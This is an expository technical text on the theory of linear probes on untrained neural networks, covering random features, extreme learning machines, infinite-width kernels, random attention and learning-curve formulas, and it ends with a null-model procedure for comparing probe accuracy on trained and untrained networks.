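The condition on $\alpha$ excludes functions that rely heavily on features the random draw rarely produces. For cosine features, it requires the function's Fourier transform to stay below $C\,p(w)$ at every frequency. The bound is relative to the best function in this class, so if every function in the class predicts the label badly, the bound can hold while the probe does badly too.

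The $1/\sqrt N$ term comes from sampling error, as in an opinion poll. Suppose $f$ belongs to the class and each randomly drawn feature has weight $\alpha(w_i)/p(w_i)$, which is at most $C$ in size. The expected value of one weighted feature is then $f(x)$, so the average of $N$ of them differs from $f$ by an amount of order $C/\sqrt N$. The $1/\sqrt n$ term comes from a limit on how well the class can memorise random labels. The average product of any one feature with $n$ coin-toss labels is typically at most $1/\sqrt n$. Since the sizes of the coefficients add up to at most $C$, no allowed combination can be expected to match random labels by more than $C/\sqrt n$ on average, however many features there are.

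Halving either term takes four times as many features or examples. The constant $C$ often matters more. With $\delta=0.05$ and 768 features, the proof guarantees a root-mean-square approximation error below about 0.12 if $C=1$, but only below 1.2 if $C=10$. For labels of $\pm1$, the second guarantee is useless because always answering 0 gives an error of 1. In high dimensions, $C$ can be extremely large even for simple targets. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that this can happen even when the target is a single ReLU unit.

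In practice, Rahimi and Recht left out the limit on the coefficients. On Adult, the largest fitted coefficient shrank in proportion to $1/N$, so the bound's condition still held. They also compared random features with AdaBoost, a method that selects its features one at a time to fit the data. Each feature was a "decision stump", which checks whether one input coordinate is above a threshold. More stumps were needed to reach the same accuracy when they were chosen at random, but the whole procedure was still ten to a thousand times faster. Random stumps worked even on a dataset in which about 200 of the 223 input coordinates were irrelevant.

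### Extreme learning machines and exact fitting

In *Extreme learning machine*, Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006) used another name for the same construction and proved a different kind of theorem about it. Their method draws $w_i$ and $b_i$ at random and computes the matrix $H$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is the activation of unit $i$ on example $j$. It then solves $Ha=y$ by least squares, choosing the shortest coefficient vector if there are several solutions. Under the theorem, $H$ is invertible with probability 1 if $N=n$, the inputs are distinct and $\sigma$ is infinitely differentiable.

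When $H$ is invertible, the coefficients $a=H^{-1}y$ fit every example exactly. Invertibility does not depend on the labels, so the same units can fit the true labels, shuffled labels or coin tosses. This is the counterpart, for numerical labels, of Cover's result that a hyperplane can separate every labelling when $n$ is at most $N$. A network that fits 1,000 coin tosses exactly with 1,000 units still gets about half of the next tosses wrong. Huang and colleagues based their case for good predictions on a different argument, that networks with small output weights tend to generalise better. They also noted that $N$ is much smaller than $n$ in most applications, so an exact fit may not exist.

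As stated, the theorem is false. Perfilieva, Madrid and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Theoretical Framework of the Extreme Learning Machine*, point out that a constant function is infinitely differentiable but makes all entries of $H$ equal. Squaring also fails once $n$ exceeds the number of dimensions that squaring units can span. The original proof derives infinitely many equations in $n-1$ unknowns and wrongly assumes that such a system cannot have a solution. Perfilieva and colleagues' replacement theorem requires the $n$ inputs to be linearly independent, which is possible only if $n$ is at most $d$. In that case, a weighted sum of the raw inputs can fit any labels without the random layer.

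For the common sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, however, the original statement is true. There is a direction along which all $n$ inputs have different positions. If the sigmoids are steep steps along this direction, one just before each successive input, $H$ is almost a triangular matrix of ones, so its determinant is not zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is zero with probability 0 when the parameters come from a continuous distribution.

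A matrix can be invertible in theory but too close to singular for a computer to invert accurately. Perfilieva and colleagues fitted 400 sigmoid units to 400 points with a single input and rapidly oscillating target values. The fitted values stayed near zero, far from the targets. They present this as a counterexample, but rounding error is the more likely cause, because random sigmoids of one input are often so alike that $H$ is nearly singular. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not infinitely differentiable. With ReLU, one in sixteen random draws failed to fit XOR, even though three units and an offset gave as many coefficients as examples.

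### The dispute over priority

Extreme learning machines became popular, and other researchers objected that the idea was not new. Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on “The Extreme Learning Machine”*, traced it to work by Broomhead and Lowe from 1988 and to the random vector functional-link networks of Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues in the 1990s. They concluded that a new name was unnecessary. An anonymous letter, which Gelman (2015), in *Pass the popcorn*, reproduced without taking a side, added a 1992 paper by Schmidt and colleagues. The three designs are very close:

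| Design | Fitted function |
|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine | $\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$ |
| Schmidt and colleagues | $\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)+c$ |
| Functional-link network | $\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)+v\cdot x$ |

In *What are Extreme Learning Machines?*, Huang (2015) replied that the differences were subtle but crucial, and that the earlier work lacked the theory. According to Huang, Schmidt and colleagues had reported only experiments on artificial data, and Igelnik and Pao had proved universal approximation for functional-link networks only when the biases were calculated from the training inputs. Huang wrote that the newer theorems allowed all the parameters to be random and covered many more kinds of unit, and that publications on extreme learning machines had cited the earlier work since 2007. Wang and Wan credited Igelnik and Pao with a proof of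 universal approximation without mentioning the condition on the biases.

The earlier researchers clearly had the construction first, and what Huang can claim is mainly the greater generality of the later theorems. The extra terms do affect what a network can fit, though. The term $v\cdot x$ gives the linear fit direct access to the input. With both this term and an offset, a single random ReLU unit without a bias is enough for XOR. On the four corners, the first unit of the earlier draw equals

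$$h_1=0.75+0.75x_1+0.55x_2+0.55x_1x_2,$$

and subtracting the constant and the multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves a multiple of $x_1x_2$. This works for almost every draw, whereas three units without direct access failed in one draw out of sixteen. *A comprehensive evaluation of random vector functional link networks* also describes the direct links as highly beneficial. A probe has an offset, and in networks that add each layer's input back to its output it has something close to direct links as well.

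### Approximation, fitting and prediction

A random network can be a universal approximator and fit its training examples exactly, yet do no better than chance on new ones. Suppose each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of 20 inputs valued $\pm1$ is labeled by a coin toss. With enough random sigmoid units and the right coefficients, a network can reproduce every label. With 1,000 units, it can fit any 1,000 of the labels exactly. Its expected accuracy on the rest is still 50%, because the label of one combination carries no information about the label of any other.

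Huang's universal approximation theorem shows that if networks with adjustable hidden units can approximate every continuous function, then so can networks with random ones. With suitable coefficients, the error tends to zero with probability 1 as $N$ grows without limit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover learning the coefficients from examples. Fitting $n$ examples exactly with $N=n$ hidden units does not determine the function's values at other inputs. Accurate prediction at practical values of $N$ and $n$ requires an assumption about the target, such as a small $C$ in the kitchen-sink bound.

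One of Huang and colleagues' own experiments shows that exact fitting may have little to do with success. According to Perfilieva and colleagues, the task was to learn the smooth curve $\sin(x)/x$ from 5,000 examples with random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. A network with 20 random units was about as accurate as one with trained units and was 170 times faster to fit. Twenty units cannot fit 5,000 noisy values exactly, and an exact fit would have reproduced the noise. The network did well because a combination of 20 random sigmoids can closely follow a smooth curve of one variable.

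When the number of random features $N$ and the number of training examples $n$ are both limited, the smaller one determines the error. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved this under certain conditions on the kernel in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. Once $N$ is well above $n$, random features predict as well as the kernel itself, and adding more hardly helps. The distribution of the random parameters also matters. Dudek, in *Generating Random Parameters in Feedforward Neural Networks with Random Hidden Nodes*, criticises the usual practice of drawing weights and biases from the same fixed interval, because the steep, most useful part of a sigmoid may then lie outside the range of the inputs, leaving the unit almost flat or linear where the data are.

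Most of these theorems cover a single random layer. Huang doubted that two or more purely random layers would preserve useful information. Yet in Alain and Bengio's untrained network for handwritten digits, probe error was lower in later layers than at the input, so at least some deep random networks preserve the information a linear probe needs.

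## The kernel of an untrained deep network

The theory of a single random layer extends to untrained deep networks because each layer applies random weights to the output of the layer before. Once the earlier activations are fixed, each unit's weights are still independent draws. Each layer's kernel therefore follows from the similarities in the previous layer alone, by a simple rule.

### Why a wide layer has a nearly fixed kernel

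Let $h(x)$ be the $N$ activations of one layer. Unit $i$ of the next layer computes the weighted sum $z_i(x)=\sum_j W_{ij}h_j(x)+b_i$ and applies a nonlinearity $\phi$ to it. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases from one with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_b^2$. For two inputs $x$ and $y$, the sums $z_i(x)$ and $z_i(y)$ use the same random weights, so they are correlated normal variables with covariance

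$$K(x,y)=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{h(x)\cdot h(y)}{N}.$$

This number, together with $K(x,x)$ and $K(y,y)$, determines the joint distribution of $z_i(x)$ and $z_i(y)$. The units of the new layer are independent draws from this distribution, so the inner product of the new activations, divided by the width, is an average of independent terms $\phi(z_i(x))\phi(z_i(y))$. For two perpendicular inputs and ReLU units whose weighted sums have variance 1, the expected value of each term is 0.159. The average is typically within 0.017 of that value with 768 units and within 0.005 with 10,000.

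Radford Neal worked out the one-layer case in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to any number of layers. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel depends only on the nonlinearity, the depth and the two variances, and not on the random draw. Neal's version concerned Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. An infinitely wide network with random output weights is a Gaussian process. When a Gaussian process is fitted to labelled examples, its average prediction follows the same formula as ridge regression with the same kernel, so it matches what a ridge probe would predict from an infinitely wide untrained network, apart from the treatment of the offset.

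Lee and colleagues used these kernels to classify images. With 50,000 labelled handwritten digits, the best ReLU kernel reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 98.64% for the best trained network. On 45,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the kernel reached 55.66% and the trained network 53.13%. All the networks were fully connected, so every unit received input from every pixel and the architecture made no use of how the pixels were arranged. For networks of this type, fitting only a readout on random layers can work as well as training every layer.

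### Two inputs passing through ReLU layers

For ReLU units, Cho and Saul found an exact formula for the expected product in 2009. If $\theta$ is the angle defined by $\cos\theta=K(x,y)/\sqrt{K(x,x)K(y,y)}$, the covariance in the next layer is

$$K'(x,y)=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{K(x,x)K(y,y)}\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

A common choice for ReLU networks is $\sigma_w^2=2$ with no biases, which keeps $K(x,x)$ constant from layer to layer. Only the cosine similarity $c=\cos\theta$ then changes:

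$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c_\ell^2}+(\pi-\arccos c_\ell)\,c_\ell\Big).$$

Perpendicular inputs start at $c_0=0$, so $c_1=1/\pi=0.318$. The angle between them is now 1.247 radians, and the next step gives $c_2=(0.948+1.895\times0.318)/\pi=0.494$. The table shows the same calculation for this pair and for two inputs that start out similar to each other.

| ReLU layers | Perpendicular pair | Similar pair |
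|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.937 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.956 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

The gap between the two pairs shrinks from 0.9 to 0.084 in ten layers. By layer 100 it is below 0.001, and the kernel treats almost all inputs as alike.

Additional layers also let the network compute new functions. A ReLU without a bias is the sum of a linear function and an absolute value, $\max(0,t)=\tfrac12t+\tfrac12|t|$. One layer of such units can therefore produce only a linear function plus an even function, meaning one that stays the same when all inputs change sign. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ of three $\pm1$ inputs changes sign with its inputs but isn't linear, so one layer can't compute it with any number of units. A second random layer removes this restriction.

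### How the neural tangent kernel differs

A different kernel describes what happens when gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a wide network. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For a network with output $f$ and adjustable parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_P$, it is

$$\Theta(x,y)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

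Two inputs are similar under the tangent kernel if small changes to the weights tend to move the network's output on both in the same direction. The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activation that this weight multiplies. The terms for the output weights therefore add up to the kernel that a probe on the last hidden layer uses. The tangent kernel also includes terms for all the earlier weights.

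The probe's kernel and the tangent kernel can differ considerably. In a network with one ReLU layer and the usual random weights, perpendicular inputs have a normalised similarity of 0.32 under the probe's kernel but 0.16 under the tangent kernel. The tangent kernel includes extra terms for the first-layer weights, which are proportional to $x\cdot y$. These terms are zero for perpendicular inputs but double each input's similarity to itself, so the normalised similarity halves.

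At infinite width, the tangent kernel stays constant during gradient descent. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how this makes training the whole network a convex problem. Training a probe does not change the earlier weights, so the probe's score on an untrained network depends only on the kernel of the activations.

### Order, chaos and probe accuracy

Whether depth draws inputs together or scatters them depends on the two variances. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed the rule that takes the similarity $c_\ell$ to $c_{\ell+1}$. Identical inputs always stay identical, so $c=1$ is a fixed point. The fate of nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the rule there,

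$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $q^*$ is the value at which $K(x,x)$ settles. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase: the biases, which are the same for all inputs, dominate, and all inputs converge. If it is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Even close inputs then drift apart, until all pairs of different inputs have the same similarity $c^*<1$. In tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, lengths typically settled within about 4 layers and similarities within about 20.

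Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues calculated the speed of this drift in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016). The distance from the fixed point shrinks roughly as $e^{-\ell/\xi}$, where the depth scale $\xi$ equals $-1/\ln\chi_1$ in the ordered phase. It is about 9.5 layers when $\chi_1=0.9$ and about 100 when $\chi_1=0.99$. At the edge of chaos, the boundary between the phases, $\xi$ becomes infinite and the drift is slower than exponential. ReLU networks with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases have $\chi_1=1$, which explains why the later similarities in the table change so slowly.

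A probe loses accuracy in both phases, but for different reasons. Deep in the chaotic phase, a new input is equally similar to all the training examples, so a ridge probe, which predicts from those similarities, gives the same output for every new input. It can still fit the training examples perfectly, because each one remains more similar to itself than to anything else.

In the ordered phase, the differences between inputs survive but become tiny. The probe needs larger weights to amplify them, which increases the penalty on its weights. With $\chi_1=0.9$, squared distances near the fixed point shrink by a factor of about 190 in 50 layers, so the same predictions incur about 190 times the penalty. Rescaling the activations or lowering the penalty can undo much of this effect. Eventually, as Lee and colleagues note, the differences fall below the computer's numerical precision.

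For a plain untrained network, this predicts that if the label is a nonlinear function of the input, probe accuracy rises over the first few layers, then declines toward the majority-class baseline at a rate set by $\xi$. If the label is already linearly readable from the input, the random layers can improve accuracy little, and the decline can start at the first layer. The falling error that Alain and Bengio measured on handwritten digits fits the early rise in accuracy.

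The image experiments by Lee and colleagues support the later part. Accuracy was high near the edge of chaos and poor far from it, and it dropped faster with distance from the edge in deeper networks. Near the edge, depth did little harm. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the best tanh kernel had 50 layers, but with the full training sets, the best kernels had only one layer for digits and three for photographs.

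Finite width adds random distortion. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, showed that the logarithm of the distance between two nearby inputs follows a random walk over the layers, with variance proportional to depth divided by width. The walk also drifts downward at the edge of chaos calculated for infinite width. In a tanh network of width 64, this drift shrinks the typical squared distance by a factor of 14 over 100 layers.

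Caesar also estimated how much the final similarity of two inputs reveals about their original similarity. For tanh networks at the edge of chaos, the estimate is at best about $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1.2N/L)$ bits per pair after $L$ layers of width $N$. This gives 2.0 bits for 40 layers of width 512 and 0.8 bits for width 64. ReLU networks preserved fewer bits, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6. The estimate concerns similarity, not any particular label, so it does not translate directly into probe accuracy.

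### Skip connections

Skip connections add a layer's input back to its output. Since the random weights of the new layer have mean zero, the expected cross terms vanish, and the kernel of the sum is the old kernel plus the kernel of the new layer. Suppose that each new ReLU layer contributes a tenth as much squared length as the activations it joins. Writing $g(c)$ for the ReLU rule above, the similarity becomes

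$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac{c_\ell+0.1\,g(c_\ell)}{1.1}.$$

With skip connections, perpendicular inputs reach a similarity of only 0.24 after ten layers, compared with 0.87 without them. Yang (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, proved more generally that skip connections replace exponential drift with slower drift, in many cases a power law. Probe accuracy should therefore change more gradually from layer to layer, and linear pass-through should continue much deeper into the network.

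### Convolution and pooling

The architecture determines which parts of two inputs the kernel compares. A convolutional layer applies the same random filters to every small patch of an image. Let $x_p$ be patch $p$ of image $x$, let $P$ be the number of patches, and let $k$ be the kernel of the filters. If a probe reads the activations at each patch separately, its kernel is

$$\sum_{p}k(x_p,y_p),$$

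which compares only patches in the same place. If the network first averages each filter's activations over the whole image, a form of pooling, the kernel becomes

$$\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}k(x_p,y_q),$$

which compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other.

Suppose the label is whether a small cross appears anywhere in the image, and all the crosses in the training images are on the left. Without pooling, the probe learns nothing about crosses on the right. With pooling, a cross has the same effect on the features wherever it is, so the probe can recognise it in a new place but can no longer locate it. Neither recognising a cross in a new place nor locating one requires trained filters.

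### What random attention makes readable

Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers let information move between positions. Each attention head uses two weight matrices, called the query and key matrices, to compute a score for each pair of positions. The softmax function then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the token vectors using those weights.

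Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, studied one layer of many heads with random, frozen query and key matrices, and fitted only the linear part that follows. This is equivalent to fitting a probe to the heads' weighted averages. For mathematical convenience, they replaced softmax with ReLU and left out information about word order. With enough heads, the probe can learn functions of the form

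$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}F(x_0,x_i),$$

where $x_0$ is the token at the position being read, $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens it attends to, and $F$ is a sufficiently smooth function. The share of tokens of a certain type is one example. The number of labelled examples in the guarantee does not depend on $T$.

The guarantee for random fully connected features, which take all the tokens as one long input, is much weaker. For a target such as $(\beta\cdot x_0)^p$, where $\beta$ is a fixed vector, it requires about $(T/4)^p$ times as many examples. In simulations with 16 tokens, 1,000 random heads learned averages of this kind well, while 17,000 fully connected units with the same number of fitted parameters barely learned them.

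Random heads are less suited to detecting that two tokens match. Fu and colleagues noticed that in a trained BERT, the product of the query and key matrices often resembles the identity matrix, which gives high scores to similar tokens. Adding an identity matrix to the random weights greatly lowered their upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn functions of the similarity between tokens. Training the network might therefore help a probe for repeated words more than a probe for word frequencies.

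Many labels depend on a single word, such as "not". *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) defines word sensitivity as the largest relative change in the features from replacing one token vector. For random fully connected features, this sensitivity is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, because each token accounts for only $1/T$ of the squared length of a $T$-token input. Adding more random layers does not remove this limit.

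The limit affects how a linear readout generalises. Suppose that two long texts differ in one word and have opposite labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and that a readout on random fully connected features gives both the same prediction. Bombari and Mondelli proved that if the readout is refitted with only one of the texts added to the training data, it gives the other text nearly the same label as the added one, for a squared error of almost 4. This is compatible with Cover's theorem, since a hyperplane may well separate the two texts if both are in the training data.

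Random softmax attention has a word sensitivity that does not shrink with text length if the token vectors have somewhat more dimensions than the text has tokens. The proof constructs a replacement vector, not necessarily matching any real word, that attracts nearly all the attention of a large share of the other tokens. In experiments, readouts on random attention could tell apart two texts that differ in one word after fitting only one of them, but there is no theorem for this.

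The result is less favourable for ordinary tokens. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, analysed transformers that read strings of $T$ zeros and ones. Flipping one bit can change the activations at its own position by an amount that does not shrink as $T$ grows, but it changes those at any other position by at most a constant times $1/T$. This holds if layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. A linear readout of bounded size at the end of the string then cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin once the string is long enough.

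The two results are compatible because they allow different changes to the input. Bombari and Mondelli chose the new vector to produce extreme attention scores, while a bit can take only two fixed values. If 100 tokens have random scores with variance 1, the most heavily weighted one typically receives only about 7% of the attention.

Without the constant in layer normalisation, activations can change much more sharply. Even so, Kövér and colleagues proved that almost every randomly initialised transformer has strings of sensitivity zero at all sufficiently large lengths, meaning that no single bit flip in those strings changes the output. Such a transformer cannot compute the parity of all the bits at those lengths, since every flip changes the parity. It cannot even compute the value of the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. The result does not rule out computing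 the majority, since a string with 70 ones and 30 zeros keeps its majority after any single flip.

These limits may not apply at practical lengths. If the constant in layer normalisation is $10^{-5}$, a common setting, the bound on the effect of a flip can grow by a factor of 100,000 per layer, making it too loose to guarantee anything for ordinary texts. Trained transformers learned the first bit reliably at moderate lengths. A probe can also use large weights to amplify a signal of size $1/T$, though this increases the penalty.

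A probe on an untrained transformer should therefore recover a token's identity most easily at that token's own position, where skip connections also preserve it. It should be able to recover proportions and majorities from other positions as well. The identity of a particular distant token should become harder to recover as the text gets longer, and the parity of many tokens should be recoverable only in short texts.

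## Predicting probe accuracy from the kernel at initialization

So far the theory only ranks labels by how easily a probe on an untrained network should recover them. The kernel can also be used to predict the probe's score, given the input distribution and the number of labelled examples. This prediction can serve as a null model, giving the score to expect if training had added nothing.

### Eigenfunctions, eigenvalues and alignment

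For inputs from a given distribution, a kernel splits into independent functions of the input:

$$k(x,y)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\psi_i(x)\,\psi_i(y).$$

The eigenfunctions $\psi_i$ each have a mean square of 1 over the inputs, and the product of any two averages to zero. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the weight the kernel gives to $\psi_i$. When the kernel comes from a layer's activations, the eigenfunctions correspond to the principal components of those activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared activation along the $i$th direction, and $\psi_i(x)$ is the position of input $x$ along it, rescaled to a mean square of 1.

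The four corners of the XOR square give a small example. In a wide layer of ReLU units without biases, scaled so that each corner's similarity to itself is 1, neighbouring corners have a similarity of 0.318 and opposite corners a similarity of 0. When all four corners are equally common, the eigenfunctions are the constant 1, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, which is XOR. The eigenvalue of XOR is the average of one corner's similarities to all four corners, with a minus sign where the XOR labels differ, which gives $(1-0.318-0.318+0)/4=0.091$. The constant has an eigenvalue of 0.409, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have 0.25 each, so the layer can express XOR but gives it the least weight of the four.

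A label $f$ splits in the same way, $f(x)=\sum_i v_i\psi_i(x)$, where $v_i$ is the average of $f(x)\psi_i(x)$ over the inputs. If the label has mean 0 and variance 1, $v_i^2$ is the share of its variance that lies on eigenfunction $i$. Alignment is how much of the variance lies on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) measures it by adding up the shares in order of decreasing eigenvalue. If one label's running total is higher than another's at every point, the formula below predicts a lower error for the first label at every number of examples.

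### The learning-curve formula

The formula is easiest to read in the version that Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived for kernel ridge regression. They give each eigenfunction a learnability between 0 and 1,

$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the positive number that solves

$$n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

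Here $\delta$ is the ridge parameter, equal to $n\alpha$ if the probe minimises the ridge loss given in the first section. The expected squared error on new examples is then

$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\varepsilon^2\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of any random noise in the labels. Dividing $E$ by the total variance of the labels and subtracting the result from 1 gives $R^2$.

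The number $\kappa$ acts as a threshold. The probe almost fully learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$, half learns those with eigenvalues equal to $\kappa$, and barely learns those with eigenvalues far below it. Without a ridge, the learnabilities sum to $n$, the number of labelled examples, so each additional example raises the sum by one and lowers $\kappa$. Adding a ridge reduces the sum below $n$, which raises $\kappa$.

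The brackets contain the part of the label that the probe has not learned. On average over training sets, the fitted function contains $L_iv_i$ of eigenfunction $i$ instead of $v_i$, so it misses $(1-L_i)v_i$. The factor in front accounts for overfitting. In a finite sample, the unlearned part correlates by chance with functions that the probe can learn, and the probe fits these correlations. Noise has the same effect, as does any part of the label that the kernel cannot express, because its eigenvalue is zero and its learnability stays at zero.

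Simon and colleagues proved the sharing rule exactly. Without a ridge, the learnabilities of any complete set of perpendicular functions add up to $n$, whatever the kernel. An architecture can therefore make some labels easier for a probe only by making others harder. Their derivation of the error formula is approximate, because it replaces the eigenfunctions with independent normal variables that have the same variances. Canatar and colleagues had already derived the same formula with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

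### A worked example

Suppose that a kernel has 50 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.01 and 1,225 with eigenvalue 0.0002. The first group could be 50 inputs valued $\pm1$ and the second their 1,225 pairwise products. There are 400 labelled examples, no ridge and no noise, and the label's variance is split equally between the two groups. The equation for $\kappa$ is

$$400=\frac{50\times0.01}{0.01+\kappa}+\frac{1225\times0.0002}{0.0002+\kappa}.$$

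At $\kappa=0.0005$ the right-hand side is $47.6+350=397.6$, so the solution is slightly lower, at about 0.000495. Learnability is 0.953 in the first group and 0.288 in the second. The squares of all 1,275 learnabilities add up to 146.7, which makes the overfitting factor $400/253.3=1.58$. The error is

$$1.58\times(0.5\times0.047^2+0.5\times0.712^2)=0.40,$$

and $R^2$ is 0.60. Almost all the error comes from the second group.

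If a share $s$ of the variance lies on the first group, the same calculation gives $R^2\approx0.20+0.80s$. A split of 90% and 10% raises the score to 0.92, and the reverse split lowers it to 0.28. The network, inputs and number of examples are the same in all three cases.

The next table keeps the equal split and varies the number of examples.

| $n$ | $\kappa$ | Learnability, first group | Learnability, second group | Overfitting factor | $R^2$ |
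|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 4.69 | 0.88 |

With 100 examples, the probe's $R^2$ on a label that lies entirely in the second group would be $-0.29$, worse than always predicting the mean. The probe wrongly fits the label with functions from the first group, which it can fit more easily. The theory therefore predicts a negative $R^2$ on an untrained network when the label is poorly aligned, so such a result need not indicate a fault in the experiment.

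The overfitting factor rises steeply as $n$ approaches the number of eigenfunctions. If the labels also contain noise with a tenth of the signal's variance, $R^2$ falls from 0.49 at 400 examples to 0.47 at 1,000. Adding examples in this range makes the probe worse unless it has a ridge. With a ridge of $\delta=0.068$, $R^2$ at 1,000 examples is 0.68.

### From squared error to accuracy

The simplest way to apply the formula to a classification probe is to code two equally common classes as $+1$ and $-1$, fit these labels by ridge regression and take the sign of the prediction. Canatar and colleagues similarly use a separate numerical target for each class, but they predict squared error and don't show how to convert it to accuracy.

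One bound always holds. A prediction with the wrong sign is off by at least 1, so the share of wrong answers cannot exceed the mean squared error, and accuracy is at least $R^2$. It is usually much higher. For noise-free labels, a rough estimate follows from assuming that the predictions for each class form a bell curve. The centres of the curves are at $\pm\bar L$, where $\bar L=\sum_iL_iv_i^2$, and the accuracy is

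$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar L}{\sqrt{E-(1-\bar L)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With 400 examples, the equal split gives an accuracy of about 89% for an $R^2$ of 0.60. The split with only 10% on the first group gives 74% for an $R^2$ of 0.28. A probe that has learned little of a label's variance can thus have a respectable accuracy.

No formula can turn $R^2$ alone into accuracy. If a probe's predictions always have the right sign but are ten times too small, its accuracy is 100% and its $R^2$ is 0.19. Logistic regression also minimises a different loss from the one in the theory, though Simon and colleagues cite an extension to all convex losses, including the logistic loss. It is simpler to fit ridge probes to both the trained and the untrained network and compare them on the quantity the theory predicts.

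### Correcting for finite width

The formula takes the kernel as given, but a real layer of $N$ units only approximates the infinite-width kernel, which adds error. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, calculated how much. Write $z=\sum_iL_i$ and $q=\sum_iL_i^2$. Their result can then take the form

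$$n=z+\frac{\delta}{\kappa\,(1-z/N)},$$

$$E=\frac{1}{1-\Upsilon}\Big(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\frac{z-q}{N-q}\sum_iL_i(1-L_i)v_i^2+\varepsilon^2\Big),\qquad \Upsilon=\frac{z^2+q(N-2z)}{n(N-q)}.$$

The new middle term is the error added by using a random sample of features. It affects half-learned eigenfunctions most. As $N$ grows, this term vanishes and $\Upsilon$ approaches $q/n$, which recovers the earlier formula.

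In the worked example with 400 examples and no ridge, $\kappa$ is the same for any width above 400, but the score falls from 0.60 at infinite width to 0.56 with 4,096 units and 0.18 with 768. A ridge of $\delta=0.24$ raises the score at 768 units to 0.48. Without a ridge, the probe's error grows without limit as the width falls towards 400, the number of examples. An unregularised probe can therefore do badly on an untrained network whose kernel suits the label well.

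Defilippis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the relative error of their formula shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt N$. One condition is that the eigenfunctions do not deviate too far from their typical size. Another is that the features are drawn independently, so the theorem does not cover activations that include a skip connection.

### The null model for a real network

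For most networks, including those with skip connections, measuring the eigenvalues is safer than deriving them. The procedure has six steps.

1. Build a copy of the network with fresh random weights, drawn as they were before training. Run a large sample of inputs through it, record the activations of the layer in question and subtract their mean, which is the job of the probe's offset.
2. Diagonalise the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and, for each input, the values $\psi_i(x)$.
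3. Centre the label, scale it to variance 1, and average its product with each $\psi_i$ to get $v_i$. Treat any variance that no component accounts for as noise.
4. Solve for $\kappa$ with the probe's own $n$ and ridge, and calculate $R^2$.
5. Fit the probe to $n$ labelled examples from this untrained network and compare its score with the prediction. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds.
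6. Compare the score of the same probe on the trained network with the range across seeds.

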